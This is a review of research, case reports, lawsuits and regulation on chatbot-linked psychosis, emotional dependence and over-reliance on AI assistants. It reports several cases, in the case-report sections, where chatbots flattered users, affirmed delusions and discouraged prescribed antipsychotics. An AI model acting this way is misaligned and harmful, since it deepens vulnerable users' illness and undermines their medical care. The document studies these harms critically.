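| Amplifier | Made existing symptoms worse | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |

One patient fitted none of the roles. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more about the recent habits of someone who has just become psychotic. Most of the first-episode patients had already taken psychiatric medication, as had 25 of the 28 overall.

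The 0.013% is probably too low, because a case could count only if a clinician had mentioned AI in the notes. Bergson and colleagues say the figure is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but a share of patients over three years isn't comparable to a share of messages in a week. They also point out that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because the months after its release make up 57% of the period they searched and far more people were using chatbots by then.

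### One case from beginning to end

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had access to a transcript as well as the medical notes. Their patient, a man in his thirties, had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He was under stress at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years earlier. He took several drugs at a recreational event, including magic mushrooms and ketamine, and slept about five hours in total over the next six nights.

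During that week he talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to make sense of the drug experience. He had used AI at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it. He told it that he had "cracked the code" of life and asked whether he had created a parallel universe and whether his insights could make him a billionaire.

ChatGPT offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it mostly agreed with him. It told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and offered ideas for promoting his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that hospital doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

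He wrote afterwards that he had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors, and that his attachment to the chatbot pulled him away from other people. He also wrote that a conversation with a computer never has to end, because the computer can always reply.

His partner and a friend took him to the emergency department, and doctors detained him under mental health law. In hospital he agreed to take olanzapine, slept normally again and had psychological therapy. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved within two weeks, then spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped taking olanzapine but continued to recover. Several things changed at once, so the case can't show how much the ban contributed.

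Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode, and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment is stronger, because he cited its advice as a reason at the time. But people with mania often refuse medication, and he refused olanzapine again in the private hospital, where doctors judged him able to decide for himself.

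*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already psychotic and spent most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. His doctors switched him to monthly injections, limited his chatbot use and helped him join an in-person support group. He improved over about three months. If the chatbot did lead him to miss doses, it could have prolonged his illness, although it did not cause it.

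### Cause, trigger, theme or early sign

The best candidate for a case caused by a chatbot is in a Danish report, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026), because unusually few other explanations remain. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use, began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported him. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full-time.

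The case still doesn't prove that chatbot use caused the mania. Bipolar disorder often begins at about that age, seven months without symptoms doesn't rule the disorder out, and early mania could itself make someone talk to a chatbot all night.

A chatbot could instead be one trigger among several in a vulnerable person. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, sometimes for hours at night. It falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder, had been lonely, probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. About two months after the first episode she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She might have developed it without a chatbot, perhaps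 later.

On the third reading, AI supplies only the theme of the delusion. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, notes that people with psychosis have long worked the technology of their day into their delusions. The Vanderbilt records give this some support, because 28 further patients had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use. However, unlike a television, a chatbot replies to the person and may agree with the delusion.

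A case from Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. A 26-year-old medical professional, who took a prescription stimulant and had barely slept, came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through GPT-4o. The chatbot told her "You're not crazy", and her chat records show that it helped the delusion to develop. The delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and again lost sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. According to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, OpenAI responded by pointing to her medication, her lack of sleep and her own remark that she was prone to "magical thinking".

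Heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign of illness. Karthik Sarma, one of that patient's doctors, says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that he has a patient who takes a lot of showers when manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed young American adults and found that those with more signs of psychosis risk were no more likely ever to have tried AI, but had 1.7 to 2.6 times the odds of using it intensively. These results are consistent with emerging symptoms driving people to use chatbots more, but also with chatbots worsening the symptoms.

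Chat records can show what a chatbot contributed, though only for unusual users. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) volunteered their records because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer models conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and the models still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. Retiring GPT-4o therefore didn't remove the problem, although the test measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone became ill.

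### How many cases would occur by coincidence

With a billion people using chatbots, many will develop psychosis while using one even if chatbots have no effect. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. For a billion users, that gives

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000

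new cases a year, or about 5,100 a week. The 95% confidence interval runs from 220,000 to 317,000, and the true number could lie outside it, because most of the studies were European and rates vary greatly between places.

Most of these people would not be heavy users. If 1% of users talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and they have the same risk of psychosis as everyone else, about 2,660 a year would become psychotic during a period of heavy use by coincidence. Chandra and colleagues cite a tally of almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the Human Line Project, a support group. Coincidence could easily account for that many. But the tally includes only people who came forward, so it can't show that chatbots are harmless either.

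Astral Codex Ten's blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* roughly estimates that AI psychosis affects between 1 in 100,000 people a year on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. If none of them would otherwise have fallen ill, chatbots would add 10,000 to 100,000 cases a year per billion people, increasing the number of cases by 4% to 38%.

In a city of a million people, the expected number of new cases of psychosis is 266 a year, and chance alone would usually keep it between 234 and 298. The strict estimate adds ten cases, too few to notice against that variation, while the loose estimate adds 100, which would be noticeable. Even an increase of that size could have another cause, because rates of psychosis also change over time. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports that the rate in south-east London rose 28%, from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000,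 over about a decade ending in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released.

Comparing patients with similar healthy people would be a more sensitive test. If 2% of healthy people use chatbots heavily, and heavy use is unrelated to psychosis, there should be 20 heavy users among 1,000 people with a first psychosis. More than about 30 would be unlikely to occur by chance, and 60 would suggest that heavy users have roughly three times the usual risk. To rule out heavy use being an early sign of psychosis, researchers would need usage records from before the first symptoms. Companies hold these records, and patients could agree to share them.

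### Lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT.

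OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that Florida sued the company in June and British Columbia in September, and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits.

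Some of the private suits concern deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

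These are all allegations. A complaint presents one side's case, and its lawyers naturally quote the most damaging messages. The number of state suits is also a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints contain large identical passages.

Even a victory for the states might leave the medical question open, because a court could find that OpenAI misled consumers about known risks without finding that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The private suits deal with causation more directly, but they face the same difficulty as the psychiatrists, since a person may confide in ChatGPT because they are already suicidal. A settlement would not establish cause, but the suits could still produce valuable evidence if they make complete conversations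 and internal safety records public.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Emotional dependence on an AI is easiest to observe when a company takes the AI away. Zhao's deactivation experiment was poorly suited to observing it because it recruited only people willing to stop. A product change affects every user, including those who would never have volunteered.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbots, then restored it for existing users the following month. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues analysed what users wrote on Reddit before and after the removal. Many felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this were more likely to express grief and to think less of the new version. In later surveys, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human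 friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products they owned.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it to paying customers within days after an outcry. *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Some users had built their work around the model, while others described it as a companion they could not replace. Users particularly resented having no choice. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users at the time, so that could be about 900,000 people, not counting anyone who wanted GPT-4o but didn't pay for access.

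These episodes are good evidence that some people grieve for an AI. They don't show how many, because people who were upset had the most reason to post. The posts also don't measure how severe the distress was or how long it lasted. Users' anger at a company for withdrawing a product they paid for can look much like dependence. A survey of the same users before the retirement, a week after and three months after could distinguish brief annoyance from lasting loss, especially if it asked about sleep, work and who they turned to instead.

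## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

People who give up AI assistants to protect their skills or friendships also lose the assistants' benefits. Most proposed remedies therefore let people keep using assistants but change how the assistants respond or how easily they give a finished answer. Researchers have tested a few of these remedies by measuring what people can do afterwards without AI. Companies more often measure what the assistant writes, or how much people like and use it, but neither can show whether people kept their skills or friendships.

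### Comments on how learners use AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 adults in the UK practise on ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones without AI. One group practised alone. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

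Some people with the assistant also got a short comment after each problem, written by software from their chat record. Each comment described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on later problems. A bar showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The comments didn't tell anyone how much help to ask for.

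Another group was rewarded with points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. A final group got both the comments and the reward.

| Group | Asked for the complete answer | Practice score | Test score without AI |
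|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% of problems | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and comments | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, comments and reward | 10% | 78% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people who got comments asked for the complete answer on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% for those who had the assistant without comments. The people who got comments scored about 65.5% on the six-question test, compared with 60%, a difference of a third of a question (*d* of about 0.17). Their scores only matched those of people who had practised without AI.

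The evidence for even this small benefit is weak. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, the p-values would be about 0.05 for requests and 0.06 for test scores.

The reward had no detectable effect on either outcome. It made people use the assistant less overall, but that helps little if they give up useful hints along with the answers. Points that people could exchange for money might have worked better.

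The comments seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with or without the comments. But after asking for one, people who got comments asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those who didn't. Maier and colleagues had expected the comments to help people judge their own understanding, but people who got them were no better at predicting their test scores. Perhaps people were just mildly embarrassed to see a bar that read "Mostly the assistant". If so, the effect could wear off for people who see it every day.

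#### Why access to AI did no clear harm

People who had the assistant without comments or a reward did almost as well on the test as people who had no AI. Maier and colleagues think this may be because the assistant gave complete answers only to people who asked for them. Someone who typed that they were stuck would get an explanation of common denominators and still have to do the sum. Fewer than 40% of this group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu's corrected fractions experiment used the assistant mainly to get answers.

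That is plausible, but every group with AI had the same kind of assistant, so the trial didn't test it. Participants also knew in advance that they would face a test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise. The result doesn't rule out harm either, because the difference of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5, a range that includes Liu's loss of 6. A better test would randomly give people either an assistant that volunteers answers or one that waits for a request, and then test them again some weeks later.

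### Committing to an answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's answer. One such design makes people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that a doctor, for example, has a diagnosis to compare with the computer's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these designs reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's recommendation do. Explanations can even make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

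Committing first could help by showing people which answers to doubt. Suppose again that a person answers 70% of questions correctly and an assistant 90%, that the questions are all yes-or-no, and that their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they disagree on 340:

(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 270 + 70

The assistant is right in 270 of these 340 disagreements and wrong in 70. It makes only 100 errors in all, so the person can find most of them by checking the disagreements, which are about a third of its answers. But someone who always kept their own answer would be wrong in 79% of the disagreements. The person also has to answer all 1,000 questions to find the disagreements.

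Many people dislike the extra work. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that chose designs by user preference would therefore tend to reject the most effective ones.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most inclined to accept whatever the AI recommends. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on over-reliance uses multiple-choice questions with a right answer. Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's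 seems harder to apply to essays, because they would have to write the whole essay first.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict may not improve a person's judgement, even where it improves the decision. In the study of health claims that Trattner summarises, it had no lasting benefit over seeing the verdict immediately.

### Study modes, break reminders and less flattery

Several companies offer versions of their assistants for learners, and Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which emphasise guiding questions over finished solutions. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey prevented the loss of learning that ordinary GPT-4 caused. That result is encouraging for these modes, but it didn't test them. The Turkish students couldn't switch their tutor to a mode that gave answers. Maier and colleagues also cite research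 in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more reliant on the system, and other research in which students got around the restrictions.

ChatGPT also has break reminders, which OpenAI mentions in its defence against the states' lawsuits. A reminder after a long session might help someone who has lost track of time late at night. It wouldn't reach someone who depends on an assistant but talks to it only briefly. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of stopping did not detectably depend on hours of use, which is another reason to doubt that a timer addresses the main problem. A company could easily test the reminders by giving them to a random group of users and asking all users about their sleep, loneliness and social contact a few months later.

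Developers have reported more about sycophancy and emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, in its automated tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared answers also found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These are large improvements in what the model writes, but the results don't show whether users became less dependent. OpenAI also set the standard, chose the conversations and ran the tests itself.

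Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, with a lower rate elsewhere. These figures show where a remedy is most needed, though they don't measure whether any remedy works. Users also have more difficulty checking an assistant's opinion of their partner than its opinion of a spreadsheet.

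*DelusionEval*, which serves as a partial outside check, found worrying behaviour in newer models too. Its results suggest that a model can do well on its developer's tests and still behave badly when it takes over a long conversation that has already gone wrong.

### Immediate approval and longer-term interests

People rate a reply within moments of reading it. If the reply leads them to lose a friendship or miss a chance to practise a skill, they find out months later, if at all, and the company has no record linking the loss to the reply. Training on ratings therefore favours whatever people like immediately. This usually does no harm, because people also like correct and useful answers, but it becomes a problem when the pleasing answer and the useful one differ, as when someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

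In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users had seemed to like the update in tests before its release, so the usual way of judging a product had failed to reveal the fault.

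Using ratings doesn't have to lead to this outcome. The Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers. Asking people for a second rating a month later would also help, since Claude users gave lower ratings when they appeared to regret acting on its words. But later ratings wouldn't catch false beliefs or missed learning that people never notice. To catch those, companies would need to check the beliefs against the facts or test the learners without AI.

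### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI addressed this conflict in October 2026, when it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Human agency is now one of the document's five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

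*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. For example, the model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. Some of the Claude users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted might have been grateful for such a warning.

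The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a harder case. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Placing the order straight away would be wrong, and so would flatly refusing.

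The guidance on skills is similar. If a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to develop a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without giving an unwanted lecture, and let them choose between having the work done and doing it together. It should also encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for their relationships.

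The evidence suggests that these rules are closer to what people need than a timer, but they have gaps. The advice about skills applies only if the user has mentioned wanting to learn, so a junior lawyer who has never thought about learning will get a finished contract every time. Someone who badly wants cake can also get around the rules by replying that this is an exception.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The Spec is therefore evidence of what OpenAI intends, and only tests of its models and their users could show whether the new guidance protects anyone's skills or relationships.

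### Laws on dependence

Most of the laws in this area concern companion chatbots, which companies design for continuing emotional conversation. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* compares China's rules with those of several American states:

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on human-like AI services | Since July 15, 2026 | No design that induces emotional dependence or replaces real relationships; no virtual partners or relatives for minors; a prominent warning to users who seem too dependent |
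| California's SB 243 | Since January 1, 2026 | Telling users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise; procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm; break reminders every three hours for known minors |
| New York's S3008C | Since November 2025 | Detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services; reminders that they are talking to a computer |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | From January 1, 2027 | Safeguards against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation; for minors, limits on tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment |

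Of the measures described here, only China's target dependence in adults for its own sake. But they exempt work assistants, question-answering and educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they don't address the loss of skills. They could also fail to protect someone who gradually starts confiding in a writing assistant.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about who must receive the reminder after two hours of continuous use, which is one of the central requirements. Just Security describes it as applying to everyone. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it as a duty towards users who already show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. On the second reading, a provider would first have to recognise dependence, which psychologists find hard to define.

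The fines are tiny for companies of this size. They go up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases, and up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much bigger threat.

The clearest effect so far has been on products. China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, responded by shutting down user-built personas with about ten days' notice. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. As with Replika, suddenly losing a companion can itself cause distress. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and many smaller apps kept running, so some people may have transferred their attachment to companions on other apps.

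Just Security gives no measurements of how either the Chinese or the Californian law has affected loneliness, dependence or self-harm. The Chinese shutdown would be a good way to study these effects, because it happened on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. Researchers could compare people who lost a persona in July with similar users of apps that kept their personas. The law may have done some good if those who lost one were sadder in August but saw more of their friends by December, but it would have achieved little if they had moved to Maoxiang instead.

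### Is protective friction paternalistic?

Many adults would resent an assistant that pushed them to practise their writing. OpenAI gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having its models follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. Friction also takes time from every user, about ten hours a year if it adds ten seconds to each of ten requests a day. Someone who wants a tax form filled in and has no wish to learn accounting gains nothing from the delay.

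People can choose the friction for themselves, by turning on a study mode or telling the assistant what they want to learn, which avoids paternalism. But the people who most need protection may be the least likely to choose it. Students who don't notice that they are learning less, like those who used GPT Base in Turkey, have no reason to ask for a different tutor.

A default that people can easily change is a reasonable compromise. If an assistant explains a homework problem first and gives the solution on request, an adult who only wants the solution has to write one extra sentence. Comments like those in Maier's trial remove no options, although many people would want to switch them off when they aren't trying to learn. The evidence for both measures is still weak, but the objection to them is also weak. The objection is much stronger against closing down a companion an adult values when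 there is no evidence that the adult will be better off. It is weaker for children, since parents and schools already decide when they may use a calculator.

Some people may also want a limit that they can't talk their way out of. A man who has recovered from mania might want his assistant, if he starts writing to it all night again, to stop discussing his theories and suggest that he call his sister. He would be overruling his future self, which is different from a company overruling him. A remark in an old conversation would be too weak for this, because the model would treat it as a preference and ask him about it. He would need a setting that takes a day or two to change.
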